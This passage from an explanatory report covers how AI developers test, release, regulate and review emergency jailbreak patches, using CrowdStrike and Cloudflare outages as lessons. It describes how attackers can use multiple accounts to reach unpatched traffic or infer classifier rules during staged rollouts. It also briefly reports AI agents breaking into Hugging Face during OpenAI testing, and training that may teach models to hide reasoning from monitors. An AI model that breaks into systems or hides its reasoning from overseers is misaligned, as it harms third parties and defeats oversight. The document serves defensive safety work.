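| Harmless requests | 300 on subjects near the blocked one | About 2,300 per version, on many subjects | Staff read a sample of what the patch blocked in live use |
| Severe risks | 100 prompts on weapons, cyberattacks and suicide | A longer set, with several tries per prompt | The severe-risk part of the full re-evaluation |
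| Rollback | Install and remove the patch on a test system | Remove it from a small share of live traffic | A drill with the staff on call |

If an attack is already doing severe damage, the developer can release the patch after the first hour's tests and run the rest while the patch is live. In the running example, containment has slowed the attack, so the team can also do much of the first day's testing before the release at 14:00.

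### Running the five checks

Staff begin with the exact prompts in the report, because a patch that fails on those needs no further testing. They try each prompt several times because a model chooses its words partly at random. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) warns that a model that refuses a request once may still give a harmful answer if someone repeats the request.

*The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured this on a small model, Llama 3.1 8B. The researchers ran each prompt 20 times with different random settings and treated the majority result as correct. A single try matched that result 92.5% of the time, and the majority of three tries matched it 95% of the time. The researchers recommend at least three tries per prompt. But a jailbreak succeeds if an attacker gets even one harmful answer in 20 tries, so staff should count a prompt as a failure if any try gets through,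 rather than going by the majority.

The earlier failures are jailbreaks the developer has already fixed. A classifier that runs alongside the existing ones shouldn't reopen them, so testing one example of each is usually enough. A rollback or a retrained model could reopen any of them, so it needs the longer test.

The patch should also be tested on harmless requests, because one that made the model refuse everything would get a perfect score on the attacks. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) notes that models still often refuse too little or too much, and that the public benchmark JailbreakBench tests for both. The harmless set should include everyday questions that sound related to the blocked subject. When Anthropic narrowed Fable 5's biology classifier in August 2026, it expected far fewer interruptions to questions about lab results, symptoms and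 schoolwork.

The test for severe risks covers subjects that the patch was not meant to affect. A hurried change to routing, for example, could send weapons questions to a model with weaker safeguards. Testing a hundred prompts can show that a safeguard has failed badly, but not that it has weakened slightly. If the model gave harmful answers to 10% of such prompts, staff would almost certainly see at least one. If the rate were 1%, they would have a 37% chance of seeing none.

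A team that rehearses the rollback learns whether it works and how long it takes. It can take much longer than the minutes a team might plan for. OpenAI's return to the earlier GPT-4o took about a day. After removing the patch, staff should rerun a few tests to confirm that the old behaviour has come back.

A system prompt edit needs an especially broad set of tests, and running a narrow set for longer doesn't make up for what it leaves out. In April 2026 Anthropic added a line to the prompt of Claude Code, its programming tool, to shorten the model's replies. Several weeks of internal tests had shown no decline. After users complained that the tool had got worse, staff ran a wider set, and one test showed a 3% drop for two models. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company withdrew the line four days after releasing it. It now runs a broad set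 of tests on each model for every change to that prompt, and removes lines one at a time to see what each does. This fault affected code quality, but narrow tests could miss a safety fault in the same way.

### What a small test can establish

Suppose a patched model fails on a share p of attacks. The chance that it passes n independent tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives

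p ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This is the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n clean tests. If the true rate were any higher, a clean result would turn up less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended the rule to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. They limited it to samples of more than 30.

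| Clean tests | Upper bound on failure rate | Chance of missing a 1% rate | Chance of missing a 0.1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 37% | 90% |
| 300 | 1% | 5% | 74% |
| 520 | 0.57% | 0.5% | 59% |
| 2,100 | 0.14% | Almost none | 12% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | Almost none | 5% |

*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the same arithmetic to public sets of harmful prompts. The widely used AdvBench has 520 prompts, and the largest set the paper reviews has 2,100. Neither is big enough to rule out a failure rate of one in a thousand with 95% confidence. A developer with only an afternoon to test should report the upper bound on the failure rate along with the clean result. This requires no extra testing and keeps a manager from reading "no failures" as "no risk".

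In the Saturday test, three of 400 variants got through, a rate of 0.75% with an upper bound of about 1.9%. An attacker can keep trying, and if each try had a 0.75% chance of success, about 90 tries would give an even chance of getting through at least once. So the developer also needs a system that detects when one account has triggered the classifier dozens of times in an hour.

Measuring side effects takes more tests, because the old version also refuses some harmless requests and staff have to detect an increase. If the old version wrongly refuses a share p₁ and the patched one a share p₂, the number of requests needed for each version is roughly

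n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

The 7.85 comes from accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm and requiring 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real increase of that size. Detecting a rise from 1% to 2% takes about 2,300 requests per version, and a rise from 1% to 1.5% takes about 7,700. A rise from 1% to 5% takes only about 280, so the 300 requests in the first hour can catch a patch that is badly over-cautious.

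The team needs fewer requests if it sends the same ones to both versions and the patch can only add refusals, as an extra classifier does. About 800 requests would then be enough to detect a rise in the refusal rate from 1% to 2%, if the rest of the system behaves the same way both times. Staff also save time by reading only the requests on which the two versions differ. On Saturday the new classifier wrongly blocked 46 of 2,000 harmless coding requests, few enough for one person to read in under an hour. That result puts its true error rate on such requests between about 1.7% and 3.0%.

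The developer should decide before seeing the results whether a rate of up to 3% is acceptable, because by Saturday afternoon everyone will want the patch to pass.

### Why attackers break the assumption

The 3/n rule assumes that the tests are independent and that they resemble the requests the system will receive in use. Requests from ordinary customers come fairly close to meeting these assumptions. For example, one person's question about a spreadsheet doesn't depend on whether the classifier blocked someone else's.

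Attackers see which prompt failed, change it and try again, and when one of them finds a gap, the others copy it. A gap that made up 1% of Saturday's test prompts could be used in every attack on Sunday. The bound of 1% after 300 clean tests therefore applies to further prompts of the kind that staff tried, but not to attacks that nobody thought of.

The test prompts may not be independent either. Suppose a language model writes 300 variants by paraphrasing 30 ideas ten times each. If all ten paraphrases of an idea tend to succeed or fail together, the team has run only about 30 independent tests, and the upper bound is close to 10%. Testing one prompt per idea would have given the team almost as much information. Several people could write the variants instead, including someone who hasn't seen how the patch works.

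Results also depend on how staff run the test. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* found that changing the procedure moved one family of attacks from the top of a ranking to the bottom. The team should test the old and new versions with the same settings, grading method and number of tries, and record these for the post-hoc review.

None of this replaces a skilled person who attacks the patch and adapts to what it blocks. If two testers spend three hours without getting past it, that is useful evidence, but nobody can calculate a failure rate from it, so the approval record should give the number of testers, the hours they spent and what they tried.

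### CrowdStrike's fast channel

Two security companies have shown what can happen when urgent updates skip the checks that ordinary software gets. CrowdStrike makes a sensor, a program that customers install on their computers to detect attacks. CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) describes two ways of updating it. In the first, CrowdStrike put a new version of the sensor through automated and manual tests, then released it to its own staff, then to early adopters, and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind.

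The other channel carried Rapid Response Content, which defined the suspicious behaviour the sensor should detect. CrowdStrike treated this as configuration data, not code. A program called the Content Validator checked each update, but the company didn't release these updates in stages.

The update of Friday 19 July 2024 was a routine update to gather data on possible new attack techniques. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the fault to February, when the company introduced a new type of template. Its definition listed 21 input fields, but the sensor supplied only 20. Nobody noticed, because every test and all four earlier updates had a wildcard in the last field. A wildcard matches anything, so the sensor never tried to read the missing value.

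One of the two items released on 19 July gave a specific pattern for the 21st field. The validator checked the file as if the sensor would supply all 21 inputs, and passed it. The sensor then tried to read a 21st value, went past the end of the data and crashed Windows.

The automated tests of the template had used 12 fixed cases, all with the wildcard, so more cases like them would not have exposed the fault. The four successful updates gave CrowdStrike confidence in the channel, but none had used the broken part. An AI developer could make the same mistake by testing a classifier without the system prompt and routing it runs with, or by assuming that a fifth classifier patch is safe because the first four were.

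CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. Microsoft estimated that the file had affected 8.5 million devices, fewer than 1% of all Windows machines. Fortune (2024) reported that emergency phone lines failed, airlines delayed or cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed procedures. The insurer Parametrix estimated that Fortune 500 companies, excluding Microsoft, lost $5.4 billion and said the worldwide cost could be $15 billion, according to Semafor.

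Withdrawing the file protected computers that hadn't yet received it, but those already stuck restarting still needed repair. About 99% of sensors were back online by 29 July, ten days later. Rehearsing the release on one test machine would have shown both the crash and how hard it was to undo.

CrowdStrike addressed each part of the failure. It corrected the number of inputs and made the sensor check that number before reading them. Its automated tests now put a specific pattern in every field, and staff test each new update instead of relying on tests of the first. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) lists staged release among the changes in place by 6 August. An update now goes first to a small trial group, and CrowdStrike gathers data at each stage before widening the release. Customers can also choose when and where they receive updates.

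CrowdStrike hired two outside firms to review its code and release process, but most of what is known about the failure still comes from the company itself. Dustin Childs of Trend Micro, a competitor, praised CrowdStrike's response to the crisis but told TechTarget that he didn't think the company was being fully transparent (*CrowdStrike details errors that led to mass IT outage*).

### Cloudflare's two outages

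Cloudflare, which carries traffic for websites and screens it for attacks, had a gap much like CrowdStrike's. Its *Code Orange* (2025) acknowledges that the company released software in stages but sent configuration changes to its whole network within seconds.

Cloudflare's outage on 18 November 2025 was caused by a file used by its bot detector, a machine-learning model that judges whether a visitor is a person or a program. Cloudflare refreshed the file every few minutes to keep up with attackers. A change to database permissions filled the file with duplicate entries, which pushed it past a limit in the software that read it. The software failed, and websites began showing errors at about 11:20 UTC.

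At first the database produced good and bad files in turn, so the network kept recovering and failing. Engineers suspected an attack. They eventually stopped sending out new files and distributed an earlier one, and most traffic was flowing by 14:30, according to Cloudflare (2025).

The older version of the software, which some customers still used, didn't fail visibly. It gave every visitor a bot score of zero, so customers who blocked suspected bots would have turned away many real people. A bad model patch is also more likely to give wrong results without any visible failure than to cause a crash.

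The second outage, on 5 December, came from an emergency response. Cloudflare was protecting customers against a newly disclosed flaw in React, a popular tool for building websites. To examine requests fully, it had to raise the amount of each request it held in memory from 128 kilobytes to 1 megabyte. It released this change gradually.

During the release, engineers saw that an internal test tool couldn't handle the larger size. They didn't need the tool at the time and it had no effect on customers, so they switched it off. That second change went through the fast configuration system and reached every server within seconds. On some servers, it triggered a years-old programming error. Cloudflare (2025) reported that the error affected customers who accounted for about 28% of its web (HTTP) traffic from 08:47 to 09:12 UTC.

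The engineers had followed the written procedure for switching off a rule, but nobody had ever used it on a rule of that type. Developers rely on switches like these for containment, so an AI company should try each one before it needs it. The company should also treat any supporting change as part of the patch. An engineer might test a new classifier for hours, then raise a time limit or turn off a logging tool to make room for it, and release that second change everywhere at once because it looks trivial.

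Cloudflare began planning staged configuration releases after the November outage but hadn't finished the work by December. It says the work was complete by May 2026. A new system called Snapstone bundles a configuration change into a package, releases it gradually and automatically reverses it if problems appear. Most internal configuration changes no longer reach the whole network at once. In some services, updates go to free customers first and to the most critical traffic last.

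Cloudflare also changed what happens when a server gets a file it can't read. The server should keep using the last good version. If there isn't one, each service either lets traffic through or blocks it, depending on which does less harm. Cloudflare chose to let traffic through for the bot detector. A safety classifier that guards against weapons questions should block requests instead, because letting them all through would remove the safeguard.

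In both outages, Cloudflare's own access controls delayed the repair, and some of the tools engineers needed failed along with the network. Only a handful of people could use the emergency access routes, and those routes reached few tools. The company has since built backup routes for 18 key services and opened them to more staff. On 7 April 2026, it held a drill with more than 200 people.

Cloudflare believes these changes would have prevented both outages, which is plausible for faults that show up as errors. But wider emergency access also lets more people change the live system, so AI developers have another reason to limit that access to containment and rollback.

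### Where staged release fits badly

A staged release works well only if faults appear quickly in the first group and the wait does little harm to everyone else, and a jailbreak patch can fail to meet both conditions.

During the release, attackers can look for traffic that doesn't have the patch. If the system chose at random which requests got the patch, an attacker could just resend the prompt. Choosing by account is better, but attackers can open many accounts. When 90% of accounts have the patch, an attacker with ten accounts still has a 65% chance that at least one doesn't. Harm therefore falls more slowly than the share of unpatched traffic, and may barely fall until the release is almost complete. In the earlier example about delay, a one-day staged release could allow nearly 10 units of harm rather than the 5 assumed there.

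An attacker with both patched and unpatched accounts can also infer what the new classifier detects by finding requests that are refused only on the patched account.

Rare faults may not appear in a small group. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day and one in a thousand concerns suicide. A release to 1% of traffic would include about 400 conversations in the first hour, probably none of them about suicide. Even if one was, the monitoring system would record the reply as ordinary. The short test for severe risks has to come before the release because the first stage can't replace it.

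Running several staged releases at once also makes faults harder to recognize. Anthropic made two other changes to Claude Code in the weeks before the prompt edit, each affecting different users at different times. Together the changes looked like a vague, inconsistent decline, and Anthropic had trouble telling the complaints from normal variation. Some staff had also been using a different build from the public one, so their experience was a poor guide to what customers saw. If a developer tries a patch on employees first, those employees need exactly the version that customers will get.

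For a new classifier, a better first stage is often to run it on all live traffic for an hour without letting it block anything, while staff read a sample of what it would have blocked. This measures wrongful refusals on real requests and leaves attackers no patched group to compare with an unpatched one. Containment has to stay on during that hour. The developer can then turn on blocking for everybody within a few minutes. Testing a prompt edit or a retrained model this way would require generating a second, hidden answer to each request, which costs more but is possible for a sample.

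If the patch needs a staged release, new and unverified accounts should get it first, since attackers can open those most easily, and customers the developer has vetted can get it later. Containment should stay on for each account until it gets the patch, so that an attacker gains little by switching accounts.

Containment should take effect everywhere at once, because switching off a feature for 5% of users does almost nothing to stop an attack, and the direct effect of switching it off is easy to predict. The developer should already have tested the switch, as Cloudflare's December outage showed.

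### What to shorten and what to keep

Time pressure is a good reason to run fewer tests of each kind. The team can cut the harmless requests from 2,300 to 300 if it accepts that it will catch only a large rise in refusals. It can postpone testing in other languages, testing of very long conversations and testing by outsiders until the patch is live, as long as the approval record lists these tests as not yet done. When the patch only adds a classifier, testing one example of each earlier jailbreak is enough.

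Some checks should stay even if the patch has to go out within the hour:

- Staff run the reported attack and some variants against the complete system, with the exact files they are about to release.
- They test harmless requests near the blocked subject.
- They run the short set of severe-risk prompts.
- They install the patch and remove it again.

The developer can run each test in minutes once the prompts and scripts exist, so it has to prepare them before any emergency. Someone other than the patch's author should choose some of the tests, so that the author can't tailor the patch to them.

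If the team can't finish even these four, or if the rollback fails on the test system, it should keep the containment in place and widen it if attacks continue.

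## What law and company policy require

Before releasing the patch on Saturday afternoon, the developer needs to know whether it is allowed to skip the full re-evaluation and whom it has to tell. No law or major company policy appears to have an emergency procedure specifically for model patches. Most would still let the developer release the new classifier without the full re-evaluation, because they require new tests when a model becomes more capable, and blocking a jailbreak doesn't make it more capable. The European Union's code of practice is stricter and may require a developer that has signed it to finish a full risk assessment before releasing a deliberate change.

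### Which changes require new tests

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capabilities: biological and chemical, cyber, and AI self-improvement. It applies to a "new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a capability threshold, unless OpenAI has already addressed the risks of that threshold in a report on its safeguards. Small updates count if they bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". Adding a classifier doesn't increase capability, but retraining the model might, and someone would have to suspect an increase before ordering the tests.

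The framework also covers significant changes in how OpenAI deploys a model, if they make the existing reports "no longer reasonably applicable". OpenAI's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, publishing its weights and adding major features. A weight patch that damaged a safeguard might also qualify, but only after someone noticed the damage.

Capability tests could easily miss a sharp drop in how often a model refuses dangerous requests. OpenAI runs these tests on a version of the model that almost never refuses, because it wants to know what a determined attacker could extract. If retraining caused such a drop, as it did with Mistral 7B, the score would be about the same before and after. The developer needs a separate test of the safeguards, and a rule based on capability gains doesn't require one.

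On 28 May, OpenAI (2026) published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with Californian and European rules. In it, OpenAI calls the older *Preparedness Framework* the foundation of its approach. The newer framework has a much lower bar for harm. It covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, while the *Preparedness Framework* starts at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI also says it "may from time to time" run "lighter-touch" evaluations, possibly when it releases an updated model. This wording doesn't require the evaluations, so an engineer who skipped them on Saturday would not be breaking the policy.

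Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect on 8 July, the company publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis when it releases a model that is "significantly more capable" than any whose risks it has already analysed in public, and for some internal models that pose much greater risks. An ordinary patch would meet neither condition.

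Anthropic must describe noteworthy changes to its safeguards, generally in the next Risk Report. Each report covers the company's models as they stood up to 30 days before publication, so a patch released just after that date might not be described until the following report. In the worst case, that would be about seven months after the patch's release.

The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* relies on safety cases, which are written arguments that a model's risks are acceptable. If a model has reached a capability level that the company considers dangerous, a governance body must accept the safety case before general release. The company may update the case and the safeguards later if monitoring gives it reason to. This version has no deadline for repairing a safeguard and no procedure for an urgent patch.

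### When a safeguard turns out to be inadequate

A jailbreak is evidence that an existing safeguard doesn't work as its developer claimed. OpenAI promises that if it finds reasonable evidence of such a failure, it will "validate the information being received and review the sufficiency of our safeguards". It sets no deadline for the review and doesn't specify whether the model stays online in the meantime.

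OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, a committee of company leaders, normally reviews the evidence and makes a recommendation, and then the chief executive or a delegate decides. The nearest thing to an emergency route is a paragraph headed "Fast-track", which lets staff ask the group to process a report urgently when a risk of severe harm develops rapidly. The group's chair should also work with OpenAI's leadership on any immediate response. The fast track shortens the wait for a review but doesn't reduce the evidence the group needs. Leadership can also act without the group, though the board can reverse leadership's decisions.

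The *Preparedness Framework* has a stricter rule among its security controls. For models with High capability, the lower of the framework's two danger thresholds, OpenAI requires a process to ensure that changes to systems are "properly authorized, documented, tested, and approved before deployment". Changes to critical infrastructure need more than one approver, and staff must be able to roll changes back. The rule has no exception for emergencies. OpenAI doesn't specify whether a system prompt or a safety classifier counts as a system, though both would under ITIL's definition of a change.

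The framework also gives staff a reason to hurry. It lists "Time to patching a new known jailbreak" as one way OpenAI might judge its safeguards, but it doesn't list how often those patches fail or break something else. A team that reported only patching time could improve it by testing less. The 2025 version also lowered the priority of safety drills in favour of continuous attempts to break the safeguards. Those attempts are valuable, but staff on call can't learn from them how long a rollback takes.

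These rules may soon change. OpenAI was preparing another version of the framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). OpenAI was still using the existing framework to classify its newest model in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September.

Anthropic's policy has no procedure for urgent patches, but it does limit what a patch may do. For models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical or biological weapons, Anthropic promises classifiers "at least as robust" as its first generation of classifiers. Even an urgent patch would break that promise if it made them weaker than the first generation.

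Under its policy, Anthropic should make "a strong attempt" to ensure that ongoing changes to its safeguards don't significantly increase risk. This commitment expressly excludes temporary changes, though Anthropic must still report noteworthy ones. The policy doesn't define how long a temporary change may last. A patch that expires after four weeks would presumably qualify, but without an expiry date, a developer could keep calling a patch temporary for a year.

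The 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* came closer to covering emergencies. Under it, the company would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels" if a model needed stronger safeguards that weren't ready. The current version has no equivalent sentence.

The most practical description of a patch is in an October 2024 plan that Anthropic (2026) still has on its website and labels non-binding. Staff would start patching once they detected a jailbreak. If they couldn't deploy a patch immediately, they would change the model's prompt to reinforce its safety rules. They would also retrain the classifiers and test them against the new attack and realistic requests. The order makes sense if the prompt edit is only a stopgap, but the plan doesn't specify who approves it or how much testing is enough.

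### Telling the authorities

After the dispute over Fable 5, Anthropic made two promises on 30 June 2026 that are relevant to emergency patches. When it identifies a significant jailbreak or pattern of misuse, it will quickly investigate and "notify appropriate government counterparts". It will also share the safeguards it builds in response "so they can be independently tested".

Anthropic didn't say that it would wait for the results before releasing a safeguard. If the government takes a week to test a classifier, the company can deploy it on the first day and correct it later. That is sensible when people are already using a jailbreak, but the government may then be testing something that millions of people already depend on. Anthropic also didn't define "significant" or give a deadline in hours. It could fix both by choosing a level on the Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, such as CJS-3,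 and promising to notify the government within a day of any jailbreak rated that high.

The legal duties mostly begin with harm. Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a general-purpose model with systemic risk, meaning one powerful enough to cause harm on a large scale, must report serious incidents to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice, a voluntary document that developers can sign to show they comply, turns this into deadlines for the first report:

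| What the model was involved in | First report due |
|---|---|
| Serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| A serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| A death | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property, the environment or fundamental rights | 15 days |

The deadline for the first report runs from when the developer learns that its model was involved in the incident. The developer must then report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and submit a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These duties took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. A jailbreak that a researcher reports before anyone has misused it would not normally trigger any of these deadlines.

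California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, as Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) reported. Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Such incidents include a loss of control over a model that injures or kills someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines by the same figures OpenAI uses (50 people or $1 billion).

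According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, the law doesn't count a model's output as a catastrophic risk if the information is publicly available in much the same form "from a source other than a foundation model". A foundation model is a general-purpose model such as Fable 5. Anthropic defended Fable 5 by showing that other AI models could find the same software flaws. That wouldn't be enough for this exclusion, but showing that the same details were in a public database of software flaws might be.

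New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires developers to report a safety incident within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A developer that operates in both states will probably work to the 72-hour deadline, which could fall while staff are still testing the permanent fix.

### Updating the published reports

Developers report incidents after they happen, but a duty to update a safety report can delay a release. Under the EU Code, a developer must update its Model Report, the document that justifies releasing a model, if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined that justification. Examples include retraining that materially changes the model's capabilities or tendencies, a serious incident, and a near miss.

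If the developer causes the problem by deliberately changing the model, it must complete the report update, and the full risk assessment behind it, before releasing the change. The Code makes no exception for emergency fixes. A developer that provides an interim version may deliver the report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith, but it must still complete the assessment before release.

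The developer's obligations therefore depend largely on how "materially" is interpreted. Adding a classifier that only blocks more requests is unlikely to undermine the case for releasing the model. The jailbreak that made the classifier necessary might, but an update prompted by an outside discovery is only required within a reasonable time. Retraining the weights is riskier legally as well as technically, because the developer may not know whether the change is material until it has run the tests it hoped to postpone.

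OpenAI says it will update its report "as appropriate after completing a systemic risk assessment", but doesn't say whether that comes before the change goes live. It will also check every six months whether the reports on its most capable models need updating. It won't update a report if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed since the last update, if a more capable model is due within a month, or if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already assessed. The first exemption depends on the total change in capability since the last update, so a series of small patches that add up to a large change shouldn't qualify. But a gradual weakening of the safeguards could qualify, because it may leave the model's capabilities unchanged.

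California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a transparency report before or when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The law doesn't define "substantially modified", but large developers must explain in their published frameworks how they decide whether a modification qualifies. A developer could set the threshold so high that no patch would ever meet it. Anthropic has proposed a transparency rule that would require developers to update their documentation when they substantially modify a model, but it relies on the same undefined phrase.

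SB 53 requires large developers to follow the frameworks they publish under it, and Anthropic noted when endorsing the bill that companies face fines for breaking their own commitments. Not every company policy is enforceable in this way. OpenAI uses the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its Californian document, and Anthropic says it deals with SB 53 in a separate compliance framework. The "Fast-track" paragraph and the promises about Risk Reports are in other documents, so the state may find it harder to penalise a company for ignoring them.

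New York's law is similar to California's on transparency. Illinois SB 315 adds a requirement for audits. An auditor could later find out whether the developer followed its own procedure for an emergency patch, but couldn't stop a bad patch from being released. The audit would still be useful if the developer kept a record of the patch's approval, and expecting an audit gives staff a reason to complete that record properly.

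### The exception in Article 46

The EU AI Act has an exception for urgent cases, but it covers high-risk systems, such as those that employers use to choose staff or that operate critical infrastructure, and not general-purpose models. High-risk systems normally need a conformity assessment, a check against the Act's requirements, before anyone may put them into use.

Article 46 of the EU AI Act lets a national authority allow a particular high-risk system to be used before its conformity assessment is complete, for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life and health. The provider must justify its request, the permission is temporary, and the assessment must continue without undue delay. The authority must also conclude that the system meets the Act's substantive requirements, because the exception postpones only the assessment.

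Police and civil protection authorities may start using a system before they have permission if there is an urgent threat to public security or an imminent threat to somebody's life or physical safety. They must request permission during or after its use. If permission is refused, they must stop using the system at once and discard everything it produced.

This is close to the emergency procedure that IT departments use, but the penalty for failing the later review is harsher. An AI developer could also name the threat, set a time limit, and continue the review while the change is live. It couldn't copy the penalty, because people would already have the model's answers.

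The EU has postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. After that, if a patch to a general-purpose model substantially modifies a high-risk product built on it, the product will need a new conformity assessment, and the company that built the product may not have known that the model was about to change. For systems that keep learning after release, the AI Act exempts changes that the provider planned and documented at the original assessment, much as the FDA does for medical devices.

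### Two patches on the same night

Suppose the developer releases two patches on the night of 5 September 2026: the new classifier from the running example and a retrained checkpoint that refuses the reported attack more often. Staff have found no increase in capability, and nobody is known to have been hurt. No real company has to follow all these policies, but applying each one to the same two patches makes their differences easier to see.

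| Text | New classifier | Retrained weights |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, *Preparedness Framework* | Review whether the safeguards are sufficient, because one has failed | The same review; capability tests only if the patch might reach a new threshold |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | No fixed duty | Optional light evaluation; report update if capabilities changed materially |
| Anthropic, *Responsible Scaling Policy* | Describe the change in a later Risk Report if noteworthy | The same; separate analysis only if the model is significantly more capable |
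| Anthropic, promises of 30 June | Notify the US government if the jailbreak is significant; share the classifier for testing | The same notice; share the checkpoint if it counts as a safeguard |
| Google DeepMind, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2025) | Update the safety case if needed | Update the safety case if needed |
| EU Code of Practice | Probably no assessment before release | Full assessment before release if the change materially undermines the safety justification |
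| California SB 53 | Probably none | Transparency report if the developer's own criteria class the change as substantial |
| New York RAISE Act | None until 1 January 2027 | None until 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Keep records for an auditor | Keep records for an auditor |

Only the EU Code is likely to treat retraining a model very differently from adding a classifier, even though retraining is much more likely to cause damage elsewhere. Under the other texts, a developer that trusted its capability tests could release the retrained model overnight with little more formality than a classifier would require.

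Suppose the retrained model has become worse at handling conversations about suicide, and on 20 September the developer learns that the model was involved in a user's death. Under the EU Code, the first report is due within 10 days, by 30 September. In California, the developer may have nothing to report, because one death is far below the threshold for a catastrophic risk and a model that answered badly hasn't necessarily escaped control. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* wouldn't cover the death either, because the scale of harm is too small and the harm doesn't involve any of the framework's three areas.

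Another gap is that California's definition of a critical safety incident may not cover a patch by an insider. The definition includes unauthorised modification of a frontier model's weights that leads to death or injury. Someone who secretly weakened a separate safety classifier wouldn't have changed the model's weights. If the insider had persuaded colleagues to approve the change as an emergency, the company might not even class it as unauthorised.

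SB 53 lets developers define a substantial modification, so they can close part of the gap without waiting for lawmakers. Their definition could cover any retraining of a deployed model, and any patch after which known attacks succeed more often or the model refuses fewer dangerous requests. Under that definition, the company could still release the classifier on Saturday after its short tests. It would have to publish a transparency report by the time the retrained weights went live, along with its reasons for releasing them.

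## What review after the release must require

The new classifier went live on Saturday 5 September. K. Brandt, who had no part in building it, leads a review that must decide by Monday 28 September whether to keep, replace or revert it. Until then, customers depend on a patch that engineers tested for about four hours. If the reviewers only confirmed that the jailbreak no longer worked, they would repeat Saturday's first test and skip every check that engineers postponed because of the emergency.

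### What reviewers should check

IT departments have long reviewed changes after release. Microsoft's *Process 7* (2008) has staff first confirm that a change went in as planned, then judge whether it met the goal of the original request. They also audit the configuration database, the department's record of what it runs. The University of North Dakota's *IT Change Management Practice* requires a review of every emergency change, to check that nobody is misusing the emergency process and that staff have noted the root cause. EU cybersecurity rules, reproduced by myctrl.tools, require an organisation that skipped its normal procedure in an emergency to document the result and explain why it couldn't follow the procedure.

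An AI developer can adopt much of this, but it must add checks of the model's behaviour on other subjects.

| What to check | Reason | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Whether it was an emergency | Someone who exaggerated the urgency once may do it again | Existing practice |
| Whether the running files match the approved ones | Someone may have changed a file or setting during the release or since | Existing practice; fingerprints of model files are a proposal |
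| Every difference from the last fully reviewed version | Several small patches can add up to a large untested change | Proposal |
| Full re-evaluation of the version now running, including tests unrelated to the fault | The patch may have weakened a safeguard on another subject | Proposal |
| Effects on users | Real requests differ from test prompts | Existing practice; reading a sample of blocked requests is a proposal |
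| Who approved what, and when | A signature added after the release approved nothing | Existing practice |
| Why the fault was missed | The same gap could let the next fault through | Existing practice |

To judge whether there was an emergency, someone who didn't score the original report should score it twice, once using what staff knew at the time and once using what is known now. If only the second score is low, the staff made a reasonable decision on poor information. If both are low, the reviewers need to find out who pressed for the emergency route.

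Reviewers should compare the patched model with the last version that passed a full re-evaluation, even if that version is months old. If the developer has shipped three emergency patches since then, a comparison with the version just before the third would show only what that patch changed, and reviewers would never test how all three work together.

The re-evaluation must cover the whole system as customers use it, with its current prompt, classifiers and routing. Reviewers can reuse old results for the model alone if its weights haven't changed, but not for the complete system, because a patch that fixes one fault can cause problems elsewhere in the system. Drug regulators have a similar problem. *Postmarket Safety Actions for Novel Oncology Drugs Granted FDA's Accelerated Approval* cites earlier findings that drugs approved by faster routes more often need safety action later, such as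 a new warning.

To find out why a fault was missed, reviewers often have to examine what happened before the emergency. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had noticed warning signs weeks earlier, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). A review that started from the day of the break-in would not explain why nobody had acted on those signs.

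A developer can also fix one fault and leave its cause in place. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety research organisation Redwood Research, describes an example. During the training of Opus 4.6, an error let the scoring system see some of the reasoning the model wrote before answering. A model scored on its reasoning may learn to hide unwelcome thoughts, which makes it harder to monitor. Anthropic noticed this error, but a second one, which exposed about 8% of such reasoning in three models, including Opus 4.6, went unnoticed for a long time. Redwood argues that Anthropic should have reworked its development process after the first discovery.

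### The decision to keep, replace or revert

Reviews at the University of Portland lead to a decision to accept, modify or back out the change. The same choice works for a model patch:

- Keep the patch if it stops the fault, the complete system passes full re-evaluation, and the side effects are within limits that staff set before seeing the results.
- Replace it if it stops the fault but does damage that a better patch could avoid. The old patch can stay while the new one goes through normal review.
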